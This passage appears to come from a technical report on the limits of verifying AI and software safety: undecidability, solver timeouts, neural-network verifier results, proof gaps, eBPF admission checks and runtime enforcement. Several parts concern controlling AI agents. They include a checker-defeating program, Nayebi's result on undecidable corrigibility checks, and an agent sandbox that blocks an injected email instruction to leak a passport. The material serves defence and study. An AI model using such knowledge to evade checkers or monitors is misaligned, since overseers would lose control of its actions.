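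The script q consists of the checker's code plus a fixed amount of extra code. A sound rulebook of n bits therefore misses a compliant program of n plus a constant number of bits, where the constant does not depend on the rulebook. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and each q was 938 to 949 characters longer than its checker. No checker approved its own q, and none of the four scripts performed the forbidden operation in 100,000 steps.

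Adding more rules to the checker does not solve the problem, because the extended checker will also miss a safe script. But anyone who accepts that A is sound can use the argument above to prove that q is safe. They can then add q to the list of approved scripts, which gives them a new checker that misses a different safe script. Each safe script is approved by some sound checker, but no single sound checker approves all of them.

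### Unprovable truths

Gödel's incompleteness theorems place a similar limit on proofs. Gödel showed in 1931 that if a formal system is consistent, includes basic arithmetic, and has proofs that a machine can check, then some statements in it can be neither proved nor refuted, and the system cannot prove its own consistency. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that any framework rich enough to reason about a general-purpose AI will leave some true safety claims unproved.

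For example, a script might search all the proofs in a formal system for a contradiction and delete the backups if it finds one. If the system is consistent, the script is safe, but the system cannot prove this, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. A stronger system might prove the script safe, just as standard set theory proves that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. "Unprovable" therefore always means unprovable from particular axioms. In this example, a reviewer who doubted that the script was safe would also have to doubt every other proof that relies on the same axioms.

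Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, tries to derive a limit from how complicated a system's behaviour is. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. In Hasan's setting, x records one input, the system's output and the policy that the output must satisfy. The theorem is that, for large enough n, a sound formal system T can never prove a statement of the form

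> x complies with the policy, and K(x) > n.

If T could prove such a statement, a short program could search through T's proofs until it found a proof of one, and then print x. The program would need a fixed amount of code plus about log n bits to store n, so K(x) would be at most c + O(log n) for some constant c. Once n is large, this bound is less than n, which contradicts the statement that T proved.

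Complexity alone does not make a safety property hard to prove. Suppose the policy is that the output must be "do nothing". A verifier can certify every compliant case by looking at the output, even if the input is a million random characters. Hasan infers that no verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity. This does not follow, because the part T cannot prove is the claim about complexity, and the proof works just as well without the words "x complies with the policy".

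### Time limits

All of these reductions need programs with no limit on their running time. A checker can find out whether a script deletes the backups within its first T steps by running it in a sandbox for T steps.

Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can always give the answer sooner by reading the code. For any checker, there is a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, performs the forbidden operation if the verdict is "safe", and does nothing if the verdict is "unsafe". Any verdict that arrives early enough for the program to act on it is therefore wrong. If the limit is T steps, an always-correct checker must spend at least T/c steps on this program for large T, where the constant c depends on the checker and on how efficiently one program can simulate another. The program is short because it only has to store the number T, which takes about log T bits.

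Pérez-Acle tried this on eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program for the full limit was always right. Each of the other seven was wrong every time about the program written to defeat it. These included one that ran programs for half the limit, one that searched the code for the forbidden operation, and one that flipped a coin.

Real computers have finite memory, so every such question is decidable in principle. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ possible states, so after 2ᵐ steps it must have repeated one. If it has not violated the safety property by then, it never will. But 100 bits allow about 10³⁰ states, and going through them at a billion steps per second would take about 40 trillion years.

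A corrigible agent is one that accepts correction and shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that if an attacker may have modified the agent, no procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether it could ever violate corrigibility. The proof is again a reduction from the halting problem, using an agent that misbehaves only if some program stops. Nayebi argues that a randomised check can efficiently answer the question for a limited number of steps, provided that number is not too large compared with the length of the agent's description. The check does not reveal the agent's code or the user's data.

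This agrees with Pérez-Acle's result, since running an agent for that many steps is feasible. But Nayebi calls an agent safe only if the probability of a violation within the horizon is exactly zero, and sample runs alone cannot establish that. An agent that misbehaves only after a hundred coin flips in a row come up heads would pass practically any number of sample runs.

### Systems that always stop

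Melo and colleagues propose avoiding undecidability by building only AI systems that are certain to stop. An ordinary feed-forward neural network meets this condition because it performs a fixed number of calculations on each input. If the input is always L bits long, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and a reviewer could in principle run the network on all of them. Safety is then decidable, but the check is rarely practical because even a 1,000-bit input, about 125 characters of plain text, has roughly 10³⁰¹ possible values.

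A language model that stops after a fixed number of tokens always halts, but an agent that keeps calling the model until a task is done may not. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a set number of steps. The counter will also cut off long tasks that were going well. If a company restarts the agent every morning, the series of runs again has no limit, and damage from one run can carry over into the next.

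Even when programs always stop, no method can decide in every case whether they ever produce a given output, unless their inputs are limited too. Pérez-Acle describes a program that takes a number n, simulates a machine M for n steps, and outputs 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. The program stops on every input, but deciding whether it ever outputs 1 means deciding whether M ever stops. The same problem arises for an agent that reads documents of any length, so its developers have to limit the length of the documents as well as the running time to get the benefit Melo and colleagues describe.

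Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking a finite system covers only that system, and an AI that rewrites itself becomes a different system. The objection relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that no procedure can confirm every logical statement that is true of all finite structures. It is a good objection to a single certificate for all future versions. But a company can forbid its agent to modify itself and review each new version separately, so for a fixed system the main obstacle is how much work the check takes.

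Melo and colleagues do not claim that halting makes a system safe. A script that deletes the backups and then stops has halted too.

### What this means for a single system

These theorems rule out a general method that decides the safety of every script, but they do not imply that there is a particular script whose safety no method can decide. For any one script, either a program that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "unsafe" is correct. The difficulty is knowing which, and for most scripts that people write, an ordinary argument may be enough.

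The calculations about missing proofs in the previous section used d, the chance that a safe system gets a proof. Undecidability means that no sound method can prove every safe program safe. For the systems a company uses, d could still be as high as 99% or as low as 1%, and only experience with similar systems can show its value.

Pérez-Acle's experiments give some idea of how rare the hard cases are among simple programs. Among all 483,641 valid programs with up to four instructions on a small machine, every program that broke the prohibition did so by step 6. Sound methods, which gave no verdict when they lacked evidence, certified 98.2% of the programs for safety and were never wrong. For confidentiality, they certified only 42.6% of the programs whose status was known.

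Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among unsafe programs with 24 instructions, a test of 8 steps missed 30.2%, one of 16 steps missed 2.9%, and one of 32 steps missed 0.2%. Across programs of all lengths, a test of 64 steps missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

That does not make 128 steps a sensible limit for the agent's scripts. The figures leave out programs that Pérez-Acle's methods could not classify, which would include a program like the Goldbach script. Random instructions also rarely produce a long delay before a violation, whereas people often write delays into programs, as in the 29 February script. Someone who knows how the checker works can also write a program to defeat it.

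Longer tests also did not remove every error. For confidentiality, tests of 64 steps or more still wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length. Pérez-Acle examined the rejections at 1,024 and 4,096 steps and found that every rejected program published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so one output was ahead of the other wherever the test stopped.

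Before accepting undecidability as the reason for a missing proof, a reviewer can check whether the undecidability theorems apply. According to Pérez-Acle, they apply only if the language can express any computation with no limit on running time, the requirement concerns behaviour rather than code, and every verdict must come with machine-checkable evidence. Even then, a gatekeeper does not have to classify every program, provided it admits all the programs it is obliged to allow and no forbidden ones. A developer who cites undecidability should also be able to identify the part of the system that causes it, such as an unlimited search before a dangerous command. If no such part exists, it is more likely that the verification tool was too weak or ran out of time.

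## Reading an inconclusive result from a verification tool

When a verification tool finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, it returns "unknown". The right response depends on the cause, and there are five common ones.

| Why the proof is missing | Typical signs | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The property is false, but nobody has found a violation | More precise proof attempts keep failing at the same place | Search that place for a violation, using a different method |
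| The tool ran out of time | It stopped at its time limit, and smaller versions of the problem succeed | Measure how the running time grows, then split or simplify the problem |
| The approximation is too coarse | The tool finished, but reported values that can never occur | Split the inputs or use a more precise approximation |
| An assumption is missing | The reported violation is possible in the model but not in reality | State the assumption, look for evidence that it is true, and run the tool again |
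| Nobody has tried | There is no specification, tool version or log | Write the specification and run a cheap tool first |

Several causes can apply at once. For example, a tool that uses a coarse approximation often runs out of time because it has to split the problem into many cases.

### Solvers that time out

Many verification tools use an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. The formula combines a description of the system with the statement that the property fails. Any values the solver finds are therefore a counterexample, and if it shows that there are none, the property holds in the model. Rushby notes in *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* that good solvers routinely handle hundreds of thousands of terms in a few seconds, although the general problem is NP-hard, so some formulas of that size will take far longer.

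If a solver returns "unknown" after one second, with a minute still available, the formula probably contains something for which the solver has no complete method, such as products of integer variables. SMT-LIB, the standard input language for these solvers, has a command that returns the reason, and "incomplete" is one of the standard answers. In that case, more time rarely helps, but rewriting the formula might. For example, an engineer can replace an unbounded integer with the 32-bit number that the program uses.

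If the solver did use all its time, the engineer can run it on smaller versions of the problem. Suppose it takes 2 seconds for a table with 4 entries, 8 seconds for 5 entries and 32 seconds for 6. If the time keeps quadrupling, 10 entries will take a little over two hours, which fits in an overnight run, but 20 entries will take about 270 years. For a table that large, the engineer needs a different argument, such as a proof that one entry cannot affect another.

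### Approximations that are too coarse

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Its rule for subtraction is

> [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

Suppose y = x − x, with x between 0 and 1, and the property to prove is that y is at most 0.5. The property holds because y is always 0. But interval subtraction gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1], which includes numbers above 0.5, so the tool returns "unknown". The range is too wide because interval subtraction treats the two occurrences of x as if they could differ. For y to be 1, x would have to be 1 and 0 at the same time.

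Splitting the input range in half solves the problem:

> If x is in [0, 0.5], then y is in [0 − 0.5, 0.5 − 0] = [−0.5, 0.5].
> If x is in [0.5, 1], then y is in [0.5 − 1, 1 − 0.5] = [−0.5, 0.5].

Every possible x lies in one of the halves, so y is at most 0.5.

A piece of width w gives an upper bound of w, so proving that y is at most 0.1 takes ten pieces. No finite number of pieces can prove that y is at most 0, but a tool that first simplifies x − x to 0 proves it immediately. Splitting also takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs, since halving the range of each of 20 inputs produces about a million pieces.

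The false property "y is at most −0.1" also gets "unknown" from the range [−1, 1]. Splitting can never prove this property, but testing x = 0.3 refutes it because y is then 0. Trying a few concrete inputs is therefore worthwhile before running a more precise analysis.

Static analysers, which inspect a program without running it, often track the range of values each variable can take. Suppose a program sets d to 1 in one branch and to −1 in the other, then divides by d. An analyser that merges the branches into the range [−1, 1] will warn of a possible division by zero, although d is never 0. Engineers call this a false alarm. An alarm from a sound analyser means only that the analyser could not prove that line safe.

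To investigate an alarm, an engineer looks for an input that produces the bad value. If there is one, the alarm is real. If not, analysing the two branches separately or rewriting the code may remove the alarm. Some analysers are designed to find bugs rather than prove their absence, and they skip cases to keep false alarms rare. A lack of warnings from such a tool does not prove that the code is free of bugs.

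### Bounded model checking and k-induction

Bounded model checking examines every run of a system up to a fixed number of steps. Any violation it finds is real in the model, but a search that finds none proves the property only up to that number of steps. k-induction can extend the result to runs of any length. It needs proofs of two statements:

The base case is that the property holds in the first k states of every run. The step is that whenever the property holds in k consecutive states, it also holds in the next one.

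Suppose a backup job starts at stage 0 and loops through stages 0, 1 and 2. The program also contains old code in which stage 5 leads to stage 6 and stage 6 leads to stage 7, which deletes the backups. No stage leads to stage 5, so the job never reaches stage 7.

With k = 1, the proof of the induction step fails. The tool reports that the job could move from stage 6, where nothing bad has happened yet, to stage 7. The job never reaches stage 6, so this is not a real counterexample. With k = 2, the proof fails for the same reason, on the sequence 5, 6, 7. With k = 3, the proof succeeds, because no stage leads to stage 5 and so no sequence has three harmless stages before stage 7.

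If stage 5 could also repeat itself, the sequence 5, 5, …, 5, 6, 7 would make the induction step fail for every k, unless the tool required all the states in a sequence to be different. The usual remedy is to prove a stronger property. "The stage number is at most 2" is true at the start, and every move from stages 0, 1 and 2 keeps it true, so k = 1 is enough to prove it. It implies that the job never reaches stage 7.

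When the step fails, the engineer should check whether the system can reach the first state in the reported sequence. If it can, the property is false. If it cannot, the engineer looks for a stronger property that excludes that state.

### Missing assumptions and missing hints

Rushby writes a formal claim about a system as

> A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ C

which means that the claim C follows from the design S under the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ. A sound tool will not accept the claim until someone has stated every assumption it needs, so a failed proof can reveal an assumption that the designers were making without noticing.

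Rushby's example is a self-checking pair, two controllers that do the same calculation so that a disagreement reveals a fault. In the model, a faulty controller can output any value except the correct one. The model also allows both controllers to fail at once and produce the same wrong value, which a comparison would not detect. A proof that the pair catches every fault needs an assumption that rules this out. Once the assumption is explicit, Rushby suggests asking what evidence supports it, what could make it false, and what would happen if it were. In some cases the system can also monitor the assumption while it runs.

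Sometimes the tool needs a hint rather than an assumption. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) explains that users of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, often have to add assertions or loop invariants when the verifier does not succeed on its own. A loop invariant is a statement that stays true each time a loop repeats. Unlike a wrong assumption, which can make a proof worthless, a wrong hint only wastes time, because the verifier proves each hint before relying on it.

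### Neural-network verifiers

Neural-network verifiers typically check whether any small change to an input, such as slightly different pixels in an image, could change the network's answer. The leading tools calculate bounds on the possible outputs of each layer. If the final bounds are too wide, the tools split the problem into cases, as in the interval example.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how the current tools perform. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 59% of the 3,373 queries in the main track, refuted 35% and left 6% unresolved. The results varied greatly between sets of queries:

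| Queries | Total | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifiers chosen to be hard to verify | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Whole main track | 3,373 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 |

The total of 209 includes one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect.

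Some unresolved queries are more likely to be true than others. In the traffic-sign set, every query that any tool resolved was false, so the other nine may well be false too. The vision-transformer queries are more likely to be true, because the people who proposed them had already removed most of those for which an attack found a counterexample. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a set with few known counterexamples is a poor test of whether a verifier is sound, and ACT gave 10 incorrect answers on other sets.

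Timeouts can also distort comparisons between networks. In the organisers' data, one verifier tested two image classifiers on 10,000 images each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For the narrower network, it certified 66.0% of images and timed out on 6.6%. For the wider one, it certified 60.3% and timed out on 14.3%. The true figures could therefore be as high as 72.6% for the narrower network and 74.6% for the wider one, so the wider network may be more robust despite its lower certified percentage.

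The competition's scoring favors "unknown" over an uncertain answer. A correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and "unknown" scores zero, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 93.75% likely to be right. When tools disagree, the tool that reports the property false has to produce a counterexample.

Even then, rounding can make the result unclear. Verifiers often reason about exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so an input whose output is very close to the limit may violate the property on one machine and satisfy it on another. Since 2026, the organisers have accepted a counterexample whose output misses the limit by no more than 0.0001, but they do not use it to overrule another tool's proof. An engineer with a borderline result should test it on the hardware and software the system will use.

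### Violations that nobody has found

SoundnessBench, one of the competition's sets, contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding. The verifier CORA proved 14 of its 60 properties and gave no verdict on the other 46. α,β-CROWN found accepted counterexamples to 45 of those. CORA made no errors on the 46, but anyone who took the lack of a verdict as a sign that a property was probably true would have been wrong in almost every case.

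Violations can be just as hard to find in ordinary software. Help Net Security describes tests in which researchers at Anthropic had the model Claude Mythos 5 look for 21 known bugs in old versions of four software projects, using four methods. The table shows how many bugs each method found when Claude had to infer the rule that the code broke, and when the researchers stated it.

| Method | Claude inferred the rule | Researchers stated the rule |
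|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 | 20 |
| Symbolic execution, which explores program paths with a solver | 0 | 2 confirmed |
| Fuzzing with generated inputs | 0 | 1 |

In the earlier calculation, c was the chance that testing would find a violation if there was one. Judging by these tests, c is about 5% for fuzzing with a stated rule, so a clean result should hardly change anyone's mind. It may be higher for a long fuzzing campaign, because the researchers allowed only 1,000 inputs per run. The figures for the other methods may be too high, because later Claude models could recall most of the bugs disclosed before 2025 without seeing the code.

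Stating the rule nearly doubled the number of bugs that code review found and raised the number that informal proofs found from 8 to all 21. Attempting a proof can therefore be a good way to find a violation, even if nobody expects the proof to succeed, because the step that fails shows where to look.

### Runtime monitors that answer "?"

A runtime monitor watches a system while it runs and gives one of the three verdicts described earlier: true, false, or "?" when the record so far is not enough to decide between them.

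Suppose the property is that no script deletes yesterday's backup before today's is complete. The monitor's verdict is "?" while the computer is copying the files. It becomes false if a script deletes yesterday's backup during that time, and true if the copy finishes first. But for the property that no script ever deletes a backup, the verdict stays "?" for as long as the system can still run scripts, unless a script deletes one. Unlike a solver's "unknown", this "?" will not change with a faster computer or a better monitor. An engineer who needs a final verdict has to give the property an end point, such as the end of the day. Missing log entries can also cause a "?", which the engineer can resolve by repairing the logging.

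Treating "?" as "false" can be dangerous. Rushby describes how, on American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, the aircraft's fault-detection system registered a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second, treated the reading as implausible and triggered a reset. The reading was correct, because the pilots were recovering from a violent upset, and the reset left them without instruments during the recovery. A monitor that can block or replace actions, as in the runtime enforcement described in the next section, needs a rule for "?" as well as "false".

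### Gaps that a report can hide

A report can list a property as proved even though part of the proof is missing. In Lean, a user can write "sorry" in place of the proof of a lemma, a smaller result used to prove the main one. Lean gives a warning but accepts the lemma, and any theorem that depends on it then looks complete to someone who reads only the theorem. Other proof assistants have similar commands, which are useful while a proof is unfinished. Before relying on a proof, a reviewer can have the proof assistant list the axioms, or unproved assumptions, that the theorem depends on. In Lean, an unfinished lemma adds an extra axiom to that list.

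This check matters most when the proof is too long to read. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* explains that Lean checked the proof against the standard axioms and a separate tool confirmed that it proved the right statement. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard could therefore say in TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* that the proof made "no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics". A proof about software nearly always makes further assumptions, and the list should include them.

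Assumptions can also contradict each other. If one engineer assumes that a speed is above 5 and another assumes that it is below 3, any statement follows, including "this system is safe". Basir, Denney and Fischer, in *Deriving Safety Cases from Automatically Constructed Proofs*, point out that checking the proof does not reveal this problem, because each step is correct. They consider errors in the formal description of the system's domain much more common than errors in the prover. Their method turns a proof into a safety case that highlights the assumptions the proof uses, so that engineers can check them. A reviewer can also use the tool to try to prove something obviously false from the same assumptions. If this succeeds, the original proof is not evidence that the system is safe.

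Static analysers usually let an engineer mark a warning as justified, which removes it from the list of open problems. Even an excellent justification is a human judgement that can become outdated. Before the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, engineers had identified seven variables in its guidance software that could cause an error if they became too large. They protected four and left three unprotected because they believed those three would stay within limits. They had written the software for Ariane 4, where this was true. But Ariane 5 flew a different path, one of the unprotected values became too large, and the rocket was destroyed less than a minute after launch.

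A reviewer should therefore ask how many warnings have been justified, as well as how many are still open, and recheck the justifications whenever the system or its environment changes.

A bounded result can also turn into a general one as people repeat it. "No violation in the first 50 steps" becomes "no violation found" in a summary, and then "verified" on a slide. Some bounded model checkers can prove that the program never runs past the bound, which justifies the general claim, but without that proof the claim has to include the bound.

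### Properties left unproven because of cost

Often nobody has tried to prove a property because the proof would take too much work. According to Dafny, the proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler, have eight times as many lines as the compiler. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software to the years of expert effort it has required.

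In Anthropic's project with Theorem, published in October 2026, Claude wrote no-crash proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The proofs contain about 180 million lines in total, and РБК-Украина reports that a typical one is 600,000 lines long. They cover the compiled machine code rather than the source code, so they do not have to assume that the compiler is correct. Nobody has to read them, because the proof assistant Rocq checked each one. Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs is a good use of language models because if a model makes a mistake, the checker rejects the proof and the model can try again.

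Failed proofs also led to repairs. Claude found hundreds of bugs during the work, including some that years of testing had missed, and in some cases it fixed the code and then proved the fixed version. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of nearly 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory.

That bug also shows why the size limit matters. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees apply to inputs under 64 MB. A proof limited to 32 MB could have been correct and still missed the bug, and the existing proofs do not rule out a similar bug at 65 MB. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes the libraries as verified, and someone who reads only the headline could easily overlook this limit. A company that uses one of the libraries can stay within the guarantees by rejecting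 files of 64 MB or more before they reach it.

Proving the absence of crashes is also unusually convenient, because nearly every program should avoid them and the libraries already had fuzz tests that Claude could turn into specifications. Most safety properties need a specification that nobody has written yet. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs take less work, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but the project's reliance on existing tests supports their point.

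The company with the script-writing agent may now find it practical to prove that its checker never approves a script containing the deletion command, because the specification is short and the checker is an ordinary program. Easier proofs help much less with "the agent never destroys the backups", because someone must first define exactly what counts as destroying a backup and describe everything else on the machine that could do it.

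A developer who leaves a property unproved because the proof would take too much work should say when that estimate was made. An estimate from 2024 may be far too high for a property that is easy to state, and a reviewer can reasonably ask the developer to try again.

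## Replacing the property with one that can be shown

When better tools and more time have not produced a proof, an engineer can look for a different property that is provable and still useful. The table lists five common kinds of substitute in the order an engineer would usually try them. Each is illustrated with a replacement for the property that no script the agent writes ever deletes a backup.

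| Substitute | Claim about the backups | What the company gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional proof | If only one command can delete a backup, no approved script deletes one | A proof that covers every approved script | Certainty, unless it can also show that the condition is true |
| Restricted claim | No script deletes a backup in its first ten minutes | A definite answer within the limit | Any assurance beyond the limit |
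| Admission test | Only scripts without the deletion command run | A quick check that keeps unsafe scripts out | Safe scripts that fail the test |
| Runtime enforcement | The machine refuses every request to delete a backup | Protection from scripts that nobody can analyse | Scripts that need the blocked action to finish |
| Reworded requirement | Each script records a manager's approval before it first writes to the backup disk | A claim that a log entry can establish | Assurance that the approved write is harmless |

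### Conditional and restricted claims

A conditional proof keeps the property and adds an assumption. The company may be unable to prove that approved scripts do not remove backups on the real machine, because some command other than the deletion command might remove them. It can still prove the property under the assumption that only the deletion command removes backups. The proof covers scripts the agent has not written yet, and anyone who relies on it has to check only that the assumption is true of the machine.

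Replacing a property with one that holds under an assumption helps only if the assumption is easier to check than the original property. "If the agent behaves as intended, the backups are safe" is easy to prove, but it leaves the whole problem of showing that the agent behaves as intended.

A restricted claim covers fewer inputs or a shorter time, and it is most useful when the system enforces the restriction. If scripts run for an hour, the claim "No script deletes a backup in its first ten minutes" leaves the other fifty minutes uncovered, but if a timer stops every script after ten minutes, it covers the whole run. The cryptocurrency network Ethereum similarly limits the computation each transaction can use. Like the step counter described earlier, the timer also stops harmless long jobs, and checking a script in advance can still take nearly as long as running it.

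### Admitting only what passes a test

A gatekeeper that decides which programs may run does not have to identify every safe one. Pérez-Acle makes this precise with three sets of programs. P contains all the permitted programs, O contains those the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, and A contains those it does admit. The gatekeeper meets its obligations and admits nothing forbidden exactly when

> O ⊆ A ⊆ P

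The admission theorem gives the conditions for such a gatekeeper to exist. If the gatekeeper must always answer yes or no, there has to be a set A between O and P whose membership a program can decide. This is because a gatekeeper that always answers is itself a procedure for deciding A, and any such procedure can serve as the gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper may leave some programs waiting forever, the same argument shows that a program only needs to be able to eventually confirm every member of A.

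For the company, P is the set of all safe scripts, and O might be the copying scripts it needs every night. If none of those contains the deletion command, the simple checker is good enough, even though it rejects other safe scripts. But if the company promises to run every safe script, then O equals P, so A must also equal P, which the earlier undecidability results rule out. It is therefore important to write down what the gatekeeper must admit, which is easy for nightly copying and much harder for an agent with open-ended tasks.

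Pérez-Acle also measured how many safe machines a very simple test rejects. The experiment used tiny machines with a fixed number of states, and the test admitted a machine only if the forbidden operation appeared nowhere in it. Of the 2,744 machines with three states, 1,850 were safe. The test admitted 71.9% of those, but only 47.3% of the safe machines with five states. It never admitted an unsafe machine, but it rejected every safe machine that contained the forbidden operation in an unreachable state. For confidentiality, a test that forbade all publication admitted 35.3% of compliant machines with three states and 10.9% of those with five.

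The machines are finite, so these losses come from the crude test rather than from undecidability. The percentages are also a poor measure of lost work, because someone whose script fails the test over the line "if 1 is greater than 2, delete the backups" can remove the line and resubmit the script.

### The Linux kernel's verifier

The Linux verifier for eBPF programs is an admission test in daily use. It first rejects programs with unbounded loops, out-of-bounds jumps or too many instructions, as *SafeBPF* (2024) describes, and then simulates the rest to catch unsafe operations such as reading outside a permitted area of memory. Since kernel version 5.2, the verifier has inspected at most one million instructions in this simulation, across all the paths it explores, according to eBPF Docs.

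Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program writes two records, one after the other, into a buffer of 800 bytes. The first record takes up u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800, and the program allows the second at most 800 − u bytes. The second record therefore ends no later than byte

> u + (800 − u) = 800

But the verifier tracks the starting point and the length as separate ranges, each [0, 800]. Their sum is [0, 1600], so it cannot rule out a write past the end of the buffer. This is the same loss of precision as in the x − x example.

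Developers often have to rewrite their programs after such rejections. In *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) examined 72 code changes that developers had made to satisfy the verifier, and found that the original program was safe in every case. In 27 of them, the developers split up or simplified a program that was too large. In another 22, they changed the source code so that the compiler would produce instructions the verifier could analyze. The developers of one project, an in-kernel cache, had to use seven programs where the design needed only two, and to limit the size of the data the cache could handle.

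Compiler settings can affect whether the verifier accepts a program. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) includes a correct program of two short functions that the verifier rejects when the compiler runs without optimisation.

### Programs that carry their own proofs

An admission test can accept more programs if someone else finds the proofs. In proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997, the supplier of a program also provides a proof that it meets the recipient's safety policy. The recipient only has to check the proof, which is usually much easier than finding one.

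Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, proposed adding this to the Linux kernel. When the verifier cannot establish a safety condition C on some path through a program, it describes the path with a formula P and sends out

> P ∧ ¬C

which says that the program takes this path and violates C. A solver outside the kernel tries to prove that no values make the formula true. If the kernel accepts the proof, C holds on that path and verification continues. For the program with the 800-byte buffer, the proof has 33 steps, which replace the end point of the second record with u + (800 − u), simplify this to 800, and derive a contradiction from the claim that it exceeds 800.

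Sun reports that 403 of 512 previously rejected programs pass with this method. The kernel has to trust a proof checker of about 5,000 lines, but not the solver, which may have more than 500,000 lines of code.

While formalising the checker, Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it. It left some proof steps unchecked and accepted whatever conclusion the user supplied, so a forged proof could get an unsafe program into the kernel. Their replacement, Keel, is proved to accept only valid certificates. In their tests, Keel accepted every genuine certificate that the old checker had accepted, as well as 16 valid ones it had rejected, and was 1.3 times as fast.

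Keel's guarantee is conditional because it relies on components that Cai and colleagues say they trust. These are the verifier, which must build the right formula, the C compiler, the tool that prints Keel as C code, and their own formal descriptions of bit arithmetic, the C language and the kernel's functions. A bug in any of these could still let an unsafe program in.

### Blocking the event during operation

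Runtime enforcement stops a forbidden event when a program attempts it, so nobody has to predict whether the program will. The company could set the machine to block every request to delete a backup, including requests from the Goldbach script, whose safety was an open problem. Rex, the system that Jia and colleagues built, uses a timer to stop kernel programs that run too long, so nobody has to prove beforehand that they will finish. In exchange, Rex's users have to trust the compiler and other tools of the programming language Rust.

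Blocking protects a safety property but sacrifices liveness. Suppose a script deletes the oldest backup to make room for a new one. If the machine blocks the deletion, the company may get no backup that night because the disk is full.

Enforcement also requires the system to recognise the event in time and be able to stop it. A system can block a deletion command before it runs, but it cannot prevent a collision when a fast-moving car is half a metre from a wall. It has to block the earlier decision to drive that fast, and working out which decisions are safe again requires a model and a proof.

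Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, ask an AI agent to supply that proof for each action. The agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through a fixed set of tools. Each tool has a model, D, of what it might do. To call a tool with input i when the system is in state s, the agent must prove that

> for every state s′, if D(i, s, s′) then C(s′)

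where D(i, s, s′) means that the call could lead to s′, and C(s′) means that s′ respects the contract. The agent often cannot see the whole state, so the proof has to work for every state consistent with what it can see. It must also show that the model allows at least one outcome. Otherwise a call that the model does not cover would pass automatically, because every statement about all members of an empty set is true.

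In one example, a travel agent has a budget of 2,000 euros and has already committed 900. It can prove that a booking capped at 1,100 euros stays within budget, but no correct proof exists for one capped at 1,101. If a malicious email tells the agent to send the customer's passport to a stranger, the agent cannot prove that the stranger is an approved recipient, so the Airlock can stop the passport from being sent without detecting that the email is malicious.

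The Airlock refuses an action when its proof is missing, which answers the earlier question of what a monitor should do with "?". Refusing works for a hotel booking because doing nothing is usually harmless. For a moving car or an infusion pump, the designers also need a fallback action and must show that it is safe.

### Requirements that a visible act can establish

Sometimes an engineer can reword a requirement so that a log is enough to prove compliance. Pérez-Acle recommends tying it to something the program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before acting.

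"The script never writes to the backup disk without approval" is still a prohibition, so no log can prove it. It can be replaced with a requirement that a log can prove, such as "The script records approval, and does so before its first write". Once the log shows an approval with no earlier write, nothing the script does afterwards can make that claim false. However, a script that never writes and never asks for approval violates the new requirement, although it is harmless.

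The log can show whether the script recorded approval in the runs it covers, but no finite log can show that the script would do so on every possible input. To cover every input, the company can also enforce the new requirement by keeping the backup disk locked until the approval appears in the log.

Rewording can also replace a judgement that nobody knows how to formalise. The travel contract is meant to ensure that the hotel suits the family, but it requires only a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, from an AI model and prompt that both parties chose in advance. The Airlock can enforce this requirement, but a hotel rated 8 may still be wrong for the family. Similarly, a manager who approves two hundred scripts a day without reading them satisfies the approval rule but provides no protection. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement cannot fix a contract that requires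 the wrong thing.

### Proposals to base AI safety on proof

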